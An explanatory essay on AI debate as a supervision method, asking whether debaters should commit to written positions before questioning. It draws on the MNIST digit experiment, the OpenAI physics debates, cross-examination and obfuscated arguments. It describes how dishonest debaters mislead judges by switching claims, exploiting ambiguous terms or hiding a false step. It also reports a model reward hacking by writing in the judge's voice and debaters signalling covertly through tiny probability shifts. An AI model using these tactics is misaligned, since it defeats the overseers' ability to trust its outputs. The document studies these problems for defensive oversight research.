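# Should AI Debaters Commit to Written Positions Before They Are Questioned?

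## What is AI debate, and what would committing in writing first change?

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model, and the judge decides which of them is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check for themselves.

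Researchers have since run debates under many different rules. One possible rule would make both debaters commit in writing to an answer and an argument before anyone questions them. The question is whether this would help the judge decide better. Having a written opening, having to stick to it, and having to answer questions about it are three separate things that are easy to confuse.

### Why a judge might need help

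People can supervise some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, by demonstrating them. They cannot perform other tasks but can recognise when they are done well; Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. On harder tasks, a person may read an answer and its explanation and still miss a subtle flaw. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, point to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Its designers could not have trained it by asking people to approve each move, because some of its moves looked strange or wrong to human experts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that work on their own, whose full output even an expert would struggle to judge.

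Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames it as whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system, even when the overseer could not reproduce the system's reasoning. Developers often train language models by having people rate their outputs and rewarding the models for high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when the raters cannot tell true from false, this training rewards models for sounding truthful, whether or not they are.

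### One debate, step by step

The basic game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner collects the reward at the loser's expense. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by going easy on the other.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday destination. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would have missed the passport problem if the debate had ended after the two proposals, and the expedited service if it had ended after Alice's objection. The debaters supply the considerations, and the judge only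 has to settle the last point still in dispute.

Debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they call an empirical matter. In their full proposal, neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Most experiments instead assign the correct answer to one debater (the honest debater) and a wrong answer to the other (the dishonest debater), then count how often the judge picks the correct one.

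The holiday example already contains a rule about commitment. If Alice had responded to Bali by dropping Alaska and proposing Hawaii, Irving and colleagues would give Bob the win, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska and switching arguments counts as admitting defeat. They grant that this is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk. But a debate follows only one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and that line is poor evidence about the tree if a debater can switch to another branch whenever the current one fails. Written positions would commit debaters to more of what they say, and earlier.

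### Verdicts, training and consultancy

Debate can be used to decide a particular question or to train a model. In training, the judge's verdict becomes the reward, and over many debates the model learns to do whatever wins. Irving and colleagues had training in mind, after which the system could state its answer without a debate.

Most experiments test debate between existing models without training them to debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, prompted language models to debate, measured judge accuracy, and used the result as a proxy for what debate training might do. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model through debate. The model wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and, in a second role, criticised those solutions. A weaker judge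 voted eight times on each solution. The critic's reward was 1 − *r*, where *r* was the solver's share of the votes.

Without the critic, the solver learned to win the judge's approval without being right, which is called reward hacking. One way it did this was to write commentary in the judge's voice, which it did almost every time late in training. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it. This small gain required a word limit on the critic, which otherwise swayed the judge through length alone.

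A commitment rule affects the two uses of debate differently. If an honest debater makes a slip and may not correct it, it can lose a debate it should have won, which is bad for anyone who wants a verdict from that debate. Over thousands of training debates, the same penalty gives a model reason to write only what it can defend.

To learn what the opponent contributes, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single AI or human expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues meant it to represent a worst case of training on human ratings. Their judges answered questions about short stories that only the experts could read, and were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker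 AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but stayed about the same after a consultancy.

Kenton and colleagues concede in their 2024 study that consultancy may be an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant often has to argue for something false. In the variant they call open consultancy, the consultant picks its own answer. If debate beats either version, that is evidence about the effect of having an opponent, but it doesn't show whether either speaker should have to stand by what it wrote.

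### What a debater could commit to, and how firmly

Philosophers of argument studied commitment long before anyone proposed AI debate. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, defines a commitment as a publicly declared point of view, which need not match what the speaker believes. For example, a defendant may maintain his innocence while knowing he is guilty. This definition suits AI debate because a judge can read what a debater wrote but has no access to what it thinks. In these formal systems, each speaker has a set of commitments, *C*. Claiming a proposition φ changes *C* to *C* ∪ {φ}, and retracting φ removes it. Kovařík and Carey want AI debate to have similar rules. They consider it plausible, but do not prove, that consistency favours the debater who describes the world accurately.

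A debater could commit to its answer, its argument, or the meaning of its words. The answer is the easiest to fix, and experimenters usually do so by assigning it. Holding a debater to its argument takes judgement, because someone must decide whether a later statement elaborates on the original reason or introduces a new one. Holding it to its meaning is harder still, since it can repeat a sentence word for word while changing what a term refers to. One remedy, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is to question separate copies of the debater that cannot communicate with each other.

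Commitments also differ in how tightly they bind. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) describes a range of rules. The loosest only record what each side has said, and anyone may take anything back. Krabbe thinks a record alone solves little, because a retraction removes something the other side was building on, even if everyone agrees on what was said. Under stricter rules, retraction is allowed but has consequences. For instance, withdrawing one premise also removes the premises that worked together with it, and a side that withdraws its original thesis loses the dispute. The strictest rules forbid retraction.

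Krabbe argues against banning all retractions. Someone who never retracts anything, even against cogent arguments, hardly counts as reasonable, and a speaker caught in a contradiction can only resolve it by giving something up. He adds that when two people want to convince each other, their discussion can only succeed if one of them changes position. The need to correct mistakes applies to AI debate too, but this last reason does not, because a third party decides the outcome and the loser never has to concede. Krabbe proposes different rules for different kinds of commitment. An AI protocol could do the same, for example by fixing a debater's answer but letting it withdraw its reasons for a penalty.

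Two design choices remain. Debaters can submit their openings simultaneously, so that neither can tailor its text to the other's, or sequentially, so that the second debater can attack the first one's opening. Afterwards, the judge or the opponent can ask questions, or there can be no questions at all.

### The same debate with and without commitment

Take the question of which city lies farther west, Reno in Nevada or Los Angeles. The answer is Reno, by about a degree and a half of longitude, which surprises most people. Suppose the judge has no map and may look up one fact before deciding. A protocol with commitment could run like this:

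1. The honest debater gets Reno to defend, the dishonest debater Los Angeles.
2. Each files an answer, its reasons, and what it means by "farther west", without seeing the other's text.
3. Each writes one rebuttal.
4. The judge questions both, with the filings at hand.
5. A debater may explain a filed reason but may not replace it. If it withdraws the reason, the judge disregards whatever rested on it. Changing the answer or the definition loses the debate.
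6. The judge looks up one fact and gives the verdict.

The dishonest debater writes that Los Angeles is on the Pacific coast, that the California coast runs north to south, and that Reno is inland. The honest debater writes that the coast slants south-east, putting Los Angeles about four degrees east of San Francisco, while Reno is less than three degrees east of it. The judge asks the dishonest debater whether Los Angeles and San Francisco are at roughly the same longitude. It has to say yes or give up its claim that the coast runs north to south. If it says yes, the judge looks up the two cities' longitudes and finds that its argument for Los Angeles being west of Reno fails.

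If step 5 is removed and everything else stays the same, the dishonest debater responds to the same question by agreeing that the coast slants, but says this hardly matters because Reno is far across Nevada, near Utah. This is also false (Reno is close to the California border), but the judge can look up only one fact, and each new claim requires another check.

The rule can hurt the honest side too. If the honest debater had carelessly written that Reno lies west of San Francisco, it would have lost its only reason while defending the right answer. A craftier dishonest debater would have filed something vaguer, such as that Los Angeles is a coastal city and Reno is not, which is true and leaves little to challenge. How much step 5 achieves depends heavily on how specific the filings in step 2 must be.

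### Openings, binding and questions

We can thus describe any debate protocol by whether it has written openings, whether those openings bind the debaters, and whether anyone asks questions afterwards. Recent experiments differ on these three points. For example, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer solves a coding or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution.

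| Experiment | Written openings | What debaters must stick to | Questions in the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Yes, simultaneous | Assigned answer | From the judge |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Yes, simultaneous or sequential | Assigned answer | None |
| Elasky and colleagues | Yes, after the critic has seen the proposer's answer | Position chosen at the start | None |
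| Carro and colleagues | Yes, simultaneous | Assigned answer and one line of reasoning | None |

None of the four studies compares debaters who are bound to their arguments with debaters who are not. Carro and colleagues come closest, since they told debaters to keep to one coherent line of reasoning, partly to stop the two sides from drifting into saying the same thing in different words. But they gave consultants the same instruction and ran no version without it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also binds debaters through the prompt, which tells them to argue their stance to the end. The 2018 experiment on images of digits did vary commitment, but only to a named answer, with no written argument and no questions.

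Results for one setting do not transfer to another, because the settings can depend on each other. Write *A*(*o*, *b*, *q*) for judge accuracy, with 1 or 0 for openings, binding and questions. The gain from the whole package then splits into steps:

*A*(1,1,1) − *A*(0,0,0) = [*A*(1,0,0) − *A*(0,0,0)] + [*A*(1,1,0) − *A*(1,0,0)] + [*A*(1,1,1) − *A*(1,1,0)]

The middle bracket is the effect of binding when nobody asks questions. It could easily be zero, since a commitment may never matter if nobody presses the debater on it. Suppose the judge is right in 70 debates out of 100 with openings and no questions, whether or not the openings bind. Adding questions raises this to 72 if debaters may change their story and to 80 if they may not. Researchers who tested binding without questions would find no effect, and those who tested questions without binding would find a gain of two points. Both results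 would be correct, but neither would show the ten-point gain from using binding and questions together.

In the 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could question the consultant but not the debaters, so consultancy and debate differed in questioning as well as in whether there was an opponent. A clean test of commitment would include written openings and questions in both conditions, and change only whether debaters may retract their openings.

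## Why might naming a claim in advance make lying harder?

Irving and colleagues ran something close to that clean test in 2018, using images of handwritten digits instead of written openings. Making the lying debater name its digit in advance cut its wins by more than half. The test drew on their explanation of how a short debate could settle a question whose full answer is too long to read.

### One line through the argument

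A complete case for Alaska over every other holiday destination would cover beaches, temperatures, the time of year and passports, then the objections to each point, then the objections to those. Irving and colleagues think most long arguments are long because they branch like this, not because any single chain of point and counterpoint is long. A debate follows only one chain, but if both debaters make their strongest argument at every step, that chain is evidence about the others, much as one game between two Go professionals is evidence about which of them is stronger.

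If Alice could switch from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob would have to beat one destination after another, and the debate would again have to cover the whole tree. Keeping to one chain also means that a debater can win by finding a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any argument unanswered.

Suppose, for example, that Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are up to 1,000, and the judge can add and subtract but can test only one number for primality. The right answer is 168, but Alice says 170. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and she says 95 up to 500, which is right, and 75 above it, which is two too many. Bob points to the upper half. Alice splits her 75 between two quarters, Bob points to a quarter where her count is wrong, and they continue in this way. After about ten splits they reach a single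 number that Alice has miscounted, and she loses when the judge tests it.

If Alice could revise her figures, she could respond to Bob's challenge to the upper half by saying that it holds 73 primes after all and that the other two are in the lower half. Bob would then be challenging a true claim, and the debate would never go back to the lower half. So Alice has to stand by every number she gives along the way, as well as by the 170. Irving and colleagues give another example with the same structure, a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8. Once Bob defends that lemma, she cannot retreat to an earlier step, because by calling it the first mistake she accepted everything before it as correct.

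Irving and colleagues prove that, if the debaters are perfect and the judge makes no errors, such debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines a debate's query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the transcript that the judge must inspect to decide correctly, and finds that this number is very small.

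The halving trick fails when the process under dispute involves chance, because Alice could choose the random noise so that each step looks plausible while the end result is wildly unlikely. The protocol analysed in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* addresses this by making her commit earlier, to the probability that the next bit of a computation will be 1. The other debater can accept that probability, in which case the protocol draws the bit, or stop the debate and dispute it, in which case the judge checks that one claim. Because Alice has to state the probability before the draw, she can't choose the noise to suit her.

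### A game with two lies

A much smaller game isolates the effect of naming a claim. The image shows a 5, and the liar can say that it is a 6 or that it is a 7. The honest debater may reveal one bright pixel. A pixel at the right-hand end of the top bar (fact *a*) refutes the 6 but fits a 7. A pixel on the short vertical stroke on the left (fact *b*) refutes the 7 but fits a 6. This example assumes the judge treats each refutation as decisive, although real handwriting is messier.

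The liar always loses if it must name its digit first, because the honest debater reveals *a* to refute a 6 and *b* to refute a 7. But if the liar can wait, it always wins by saying 7 after seeing *a* or 6 after seeing *b*.

The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers. Let *W*(*l*, *f*) be 1 if lie *l* survives fact *f*, and 0 if it does not. The liar wins under the two rules when:

- naming first: ∃*l* ∀*f* *W*(*l*, *f*) = 1, so one lie beats every honest reply
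- naming afterwards: ∀*f* ∃*l* *W*(*l*, *f*) = 1, so for each honest reply some lie beats it

The upper condition implies the lower one, but not vice versa. Kovařík and Carey use the numerical form of this fact, max min ≤ min max, to show that the second speaker has an advantage in a model where debaters take turns revealing true facts to a judge.

Naming a lie early can never help a perfect liar, though it won't always hurt. If one pixel refuted both the 6 and the 7, the liar would lose under either rule. If no pixel could refute one of the lies, the liar would name that lie and win. The rule matters when every lie can be refuted but no single fact refutes them all. If each of *k* lies needs a different fact to refute it, the honest debater must reveal *k* facts when the liar can wait to choose a lie, but only one when the liar has to name it first.

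### The digit experiment

Irving and colleagues played a larger version of this game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their judges were two small neural networks that were never given a whole image. They trained one to recognise digits from four bright pixels chosen at random, and the other from six. Given random pixels and no debate, the judges were right 48.2% and 59.4% of the time, respectively. The researchers did not train the judges further during the debates, because that would have required knowing the right answers, and debate is meant to work without them.

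Two players saw the full image and took turns revealing bright pixels until the judge had four or six. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a wrong one. Both players were untrained and used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good a move is by trying many continuations. The search ran 10,000 trials for each move, and the judge scored the pixels at the end of each trial. Each pixel got a bonus proportional to √*N*/(1 + *n*), where *N* counts all visits from the current position and *n* counts visits to that pixel, so the search favored pixels it had visited less. After the trials, the player revealed the pixel with the most visits.

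With commitment, the judge compared its score for the true digit with its score for the liar's digit and ignored the other eight. To give the liar the best choice of digit, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies on every image, and the liar won the image if any of the nine succeeded. Picking the best of nine noisy searches gives the liar some lucky wins, so they averaged three games with different random seeds for each lie. Without this averaging, the honest player's average drops from 85.2% to 83.8% with four pixels and from 88.9% to 87.7% with six.

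Without commitment, the judge picked the digit with the highest score out of all ten, and the liar won if that digit was wrong, so the liar could in effect name its digit after the last pixel was revealed.

| Pixels | Who moves first | Honest wins, no commitment | Honest wins, commitment | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% | 32.8 |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% | 18.3 |
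| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% | 25.5 |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% | 20.0 |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% | 8.9 |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% | 14.5 |

Commitment must have helped by changing which pixels the players reveal once both know which wrong digit the liar has claimed. Narrowing the judge's choice from ten digits to two doesn't explain the gain. If the pixels are fixed and the liar names the highest-scoring wrong digit, it wins only when that digit outscores the true one, whether the judge chooses from two digits or ten.

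The gain from commitment was larger with four pixels than with six, as one would expect if the honest player's problem is having too few facts to counter too many possible lies. It was also larger when the honest player moved first, because then the liar reveals the last pixel. Without commitment, the honest player gained 17.4 points by moving second with four pixels and 14.1 with six. With commitment, the gain from moving second was about 3 points in both cases. Kovařík and Carey suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a debate is probably a poor guide to the truth if reversing the order of speaking changes the result a lot. By this measure, the game with commitment is much more reliable, even without considering its higher win rates.

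Most of the lies that still worked were false claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was especially easy. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the rules let players reveal only bright pixels. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 may be a dark spot where an 8 would have ink, and the honest player was not allowed to show one. Naming a lie in advance does not stop it when no available reply can refute it.

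### Pinning the liar down and giving the honest side a target

Commitment changed two things in this experiment. The liar could no longer switch digits, and the honest player could aim its pixels at the digit the liar had named. The two-lie game can separate these effects. If the liar seals its digit in an envelope, it can't switch, but the honest player can't aim either. When both choose at random, the honest player then wins half the time. If the liar instead announces a 6 but remains free to change it, the honest player can aim at the 6 and the liar can switch to a 7, so the announcement doesn't help the honest player.

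| Share of games the honest player wins | Liar may switch | Liar may not switch |
|---|---|---|
| Digit hidden until the pixel is out | 0 | 1/2 |
| Digit announced beforehand | 0 | 1 |

If there are *k* lies and each needs its own refutation, the honest player wins only 1/*k* of games with the sealed envelope, or one in nine when there are nine lies. Irving and colleagues compared the top left cell with the bottom right one, so their results cannot show how much of the 25.5 points came from each change. But the small game suggests that a written opening must both bind the debater, who could otherwise switch claims, and be readable by the opponent before they reply, so that they know which claim to refute. Simultaneous filing meets the second requirement as long as each debater sees the other's text before writing a rebuttal.

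A debater also needs skill to find evidence against a claim the opponent has committed to. A tree search with 10,000 tries per move can find a pixel that counts against the claim that an image shows a 6. But in a long chain of reasoning, an honest debater may know there is a mistake and be unable to find it, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments. Holding the opponent to every line of such an argument gives the honest debater many claims to attack without showing which one is wrong.

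*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) responds by changing who commits to what. One debater, the prover, breaks its argument into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, must assign a probability to each. The prover then picks a probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In earlier protocols, the opponent chose which subclaim to attack, so it had to locate the flaw. Here the estimator only has to judge how likely each subclaim is. One side still commits to a position before the other chooses what to challenge, but that position is now a set of probabilities.

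### How far the result reaches

A digit is an unusually unambiguous claim to commit to. There are ten labels, they exclude one another, and a liar that has said 6 cannot explain later that it meant something else. A liar that has committed to a sentence has much more room to reinterpret it.

Players could also choose misleading pixels, but they could not fake them. Irving and colleagues regard this restriction as essential for any debate in which the judge sees only part of the material. Two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads, for example, if nobody shows the coin. In a written debate, the liar can invent a fact or deny one that refutes the lie, so naming a claim in advance helps only if the judge can check what the debaters say afterward.

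The honest player always knew the right digit, so it never had a reason to change its mind, and the experiment could not measure any harm from forbidding it to. It also did not have to weigh evidence. A conclusion that rests on many weak pieces of evidence still stands when one of them is refuted. For such cases, Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They are not sure that focusing on a single consideration gives the right result unless the considerations combine in some simple way, such as by adding up.

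The players committed to an answer, not to an argument, which is the most important limit on applying this result to written openings. Irving and colleagues explain their result by saying that "declaring the argument to be made in advance" leaves fewer arguments to cover, but the liar declared only a digit. Most later experiments assign the answers, so this kind of commitment is already present on both sides of every comparison. When a question has only two possible answers, only one is wrong, so *k* is 1 and naming the wrong answer tells the honest debater nothing new.

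A dishonest debater that has named its claim can still choose its reasons. In the Reno example, its two stories, about a straight coastline and about Reno being near Utah, work just like the 6 and the 7 if the judge can look up only one fact. The logic of the small game therefore applies to arguments as well as answers, as the prime-counting example also suggests. The win rates do not carry over, because they don't show how many false stories a debater could tell about a coastline or how many facts it would take to refute them all.

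Irving and colleagues also built a game that comes closer to committing to an argument. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. The players may lie, but each can show the judge one real pixel. Alice says, truthfully, that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, can't admit this, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to defend the grass explanation, and each detail he adds gives Alice another claim she could use her pixel to challenge.

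Kovařík and Carey, discussing a similar exchange, list three ways for a debater to lose: contradicting its answer, contradicting something it said earlier, or making a claim specific enough for the judge to check. If Bob could take things back freely, he could lose only in the third way. When OpenAI staff played the game informally, the honest player usually won, and they often limited how fast the judge could ask for information so that the liar had time to invent a detailed story. They left formal experiments for later and reported no games in which Bob could take back what he said about the blade of grass.

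## Can a debater be held to the meaning of what it wrote?

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI staged debates between people to find rules that would let a layperson get correct answers from experts. The team found that written sentences leave a lot of room for reinterpretation. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how dishonest debaters evaded one format after another until the team began questioning them about what their own words meant.

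### Physics puzzles and evasive experts

The human debaters, one honest and one dishonest, stood in for highly capable AI systems. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

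At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time, and online workers judged the transcripts. Many workers rushed. The team switched to smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

Part of the trouble was that dishonest debaters evaded questions by ignoring them, pretending to misunderstand them, or complaining that they were too imprecise to answer. One honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if an iceberg had frozen unevenly. The opponent asked what "varying density" meant and then posed a new question, to stall and take control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and in many debates both debaters ended up restating their best point in slightly different words.

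Dishonest debaters also gained by choosing how to frame the problem. They could break it down in the wrong way and then make claims that were all true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they only attacked such a case than when they presented their own. The team therefore wanted both sides to write at the same time, make a positive argument, and attack the other's.

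Barnes and colleagues considered several ways to hold debaters to their positions, including formal styles of argument, precommitment to specific claims, and rules that narrow the debate to one part of an argument. Ambiguity was a problem for all of them, because a dishonest debater would commit to a sentence and decide what it meant only after seeing the attack.

### One sentence, two meanings

Suppose a dishonest debater wants to establish Y, which is false. It argues:

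1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.

Suppose a dishonest debater argues for Y by claiming X in line 1 and claiming that X implies Y in line 2. X has two reasonable readings. X1 is true but does not imply Y, while X2 implies Y but is false. If the honest debater attacks line 1, the dishonest debater says it meant X1. If the honest debater attacks line 2, the dishonest debater says it meant X2. Neither reading supports both lines, but the debate examines only one line.

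This happened in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater wrote that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement is the amount of water an object pushes aside. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so losing it leaves the displacement the same and nothing spills. But the ice does settle lower, so more of it lies below the waterline than before.

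"The iceberg's displacement increases" is therefore true of the ice alone (X1) and false of the ice and air together (X2). The dishonest debater could talk about the ice when the honest debater denied that the displacement had increased, and about the whole iceberg when the honest debater denied that water would spill. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but the judge then had to remember both definitions and see that the argument failed in a different place under each. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining the switch did not work reliably.

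If a phrase has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent means. This is harder when a concept takes more words to define than the judge has time to read, because any short definition leaves several readings open. The judge can't just rule against whoever is vague, since honest debaters also write vague sentences. Filing definitions in advance, as the debaters did for "farther west" in the Reno example, covers only the terms somebody thought to define.

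### Questioning the debater as it was

The team's remedy was to question a copy of the opponent, frozen at the moment it made the claim. Applied to the argument above, cross-examination works like this:

1. The dishonest debater writes that X is true and that X implies Y.
2. The protocol saves a copy of the debater at that point.
3. The honest debater asks the copy what X means. The copy has seen nothing that came later, so it does not know which line the honest debater will attack.
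4. If the copy gives reading X1, the honest debater attacks line 2. If it gives X2, the honest debater attacks line 1.
5. If the dishonest debater later gives a different reading, the honest debater shows the judge the copy's answer.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the spill does not follow. If it says both, the displacement did not increase. If it refuses to answer, the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if the copy still refuses, quote the refusals to the judge. Barnes and colleagues argue that a debater that won't say whether it accepts a claim should not be able to use that claim later.

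A written opening commits a debater to the claims it chose to include. After reading the opening, the opponent can choose other points for the debater to commit to during cross-examination.

The full rules combine this with a structured debate. Both debaters write at the same time. Each supports its position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objects to parts of the other's argument. Its opponent concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the rounds continue until no challenge remains or the debate reaches a set depth. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last round. Instead of making an argument, a debater may cross-examine the copy, with a limit of 200 characters each for the question and the answer. The debater can ask about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it prefers.

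The team also told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A debater caught in a lie should therefore lose, and the judge can accept any claim that both debaters agree on. This is easier than weighing two complete arguments against each other.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with another dispute about counting primes. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It gets five by adding the three primes up to 5 to two primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the range does contain two primes, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the only prime in the range is 7. Under cross-examination, the debater says it means above 5 and up to 10, so the honest debater attacks the count of two. If the debater had said that the range included 5, the honest debater would have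 attacked the addition.

### People cannot be copied, but models can

The team had to approximate these rules with people. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer about a term can take the debate back to the round in which the opponent first used it. The opponent settles on a meaning, and they replay the debate from there. If a debate ends without either side going back, each has in effect committed to answers that the other could predict. This version relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever.

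Another version uses teams of two. One member of each team debates while the other waits outside. The debaters also write notes about what their statements mean, which both of them can read but the judge cannot. If Alice suspects that Bob has tailored an answer to the later debate, Bob's partner reads the debate and the notes up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then sees both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team. This rewards debaters for writing down what they mean before anyone asks. The researchers had not tested this version when they published the rules, and a reader soon pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should challenge an answer whether or not it suspects anything.

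Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", but they base this on worked examples and do not compare win rates with and without it. They hope it will also handle ambiguities that take many questions to resolve, but think a mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. They also worry that training might never converge. A debater does best if its own copies can predict its answers but its opponent cannot, even though the opponent is a copy too, and Barnes and colleagues suspect that this game has no equilibrium.

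A language model is much easier to cross-examine than a person, because an experimenter can cut the transcript at the right point and run the model again from there. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the method as a debater erasing its opponent's memory of the debate and making it commit to whether a proposition is true. But published tests of the method with language models are hard to find.

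Such a test would have to limit how many answers a debater may collect. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, and the 2019 rules let a debater pick from about ten answers. If an honest model misstates its meaning once in twenty tries, asking it the same question ten times gives a dishonest opponent a 40% chance of getting a slip to show the judge. Showing the judge all ten answers would be fairer to the honest model, but the judge would have more to read.

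### An opening that nobody has to write out

In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle harder problems. Without it, even perfect debaters cannot go beyond PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. This is because a computer with enough memory to hold one transcript could find the winner by trying every possible debate in turn, reusing the same memory each time.

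With cross-examination, debate reaches NEXP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check, although the proof may be exponentially long. For a question of length 100, the proof might have 2^100 steps, far more than anyone could write down.

A dispute about a computation of 2^*n* steps shows why the copies help. The dishonest debater says that the machine starts in state A, passes through B halfway and ends in C, which is the wrong final state. The machine's memory at any moment holds more than the judge could read, so the debater's description of B has to be short, and it fits an enormous number of exact states. Some of these states follow from A and others lead to C, but none do both. The debater can choose whichever version of B suits the half being challenged, as with the iceberg's displacement.

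Now suppose the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent, taken from the start of the debate, for any single bit of the memory at any step. The copy doesn't know where the debate will go, so its answers to all possible questions form one complete record of the computation. The honest debater can act as if its opponent had written that record down. It finds a half that contains an error, then a half of that half, and after *n* halvings it reaches a single faulty step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater keeps to the record, the judge sees the error. If it changes a bit, the honest debater shows the judge the copy's answer. The dishonest debater is in effect committed to the whole record, even though the record is too long to write out and only the disputed parts are ever written.

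The judge needs to read very little even in ordinary debate. According to *Debate is efficient with your time*, if a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute the answer, a debate can be designed so that the judge decides correctly after reading at most log *s* + 3 bits of the transcript. For a trillion gates, that is about 43 bits.

Even a debater that answers accurately has some freedom in what it reports. In the protocol that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses, a debater reports one probability after another and can lose if a report is too far off. It can still adjust its reports by tiny amounts to send the judge information about something outside the debate. No single report is far enough off to lose, but the total information sent can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The proposed remedy is to compare reports over a stretch of rounds and look for a persistent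 bias.

The NEXP result assumes much more about the debaters than about the judge. The honest debater must have unlimited computing power and know how the copy would answer every question. Without that power, it may know that the record contains an error but not where the error is.

### When nobody can find the false step

A year after the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported that this also happens in practice. A dishonest debater using an obfuscated argument can state its case clearly, define its terms, answer every question consistently and still win, because neither side can find the false step.

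Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers built to be hard to factor. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. It does, and the honest debater can prove this with a standard test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there is no such factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater that could reliably identify a false one for every choice of X could factor the number. Both claims are precise, yet holding the dishonest debater to them achieves nothing.

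Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is far harder than testing for factors. But they believe that similar arguments that are harder to tell from honest ones exist for every physics question they studied.

They also give a general recipe. To argue for a false conclusion F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and A ⇒ F. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false exactly when A is true, so exactly one of the two claims is false. The debater then supports each claim with two more. To support A, for example, it picks another uncertain statement B and claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. Its argument now rests on four claims, exactly one of which is false. After ten levels it rests on 1,024 claims with one error, and a judge who checks one of them at random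 has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

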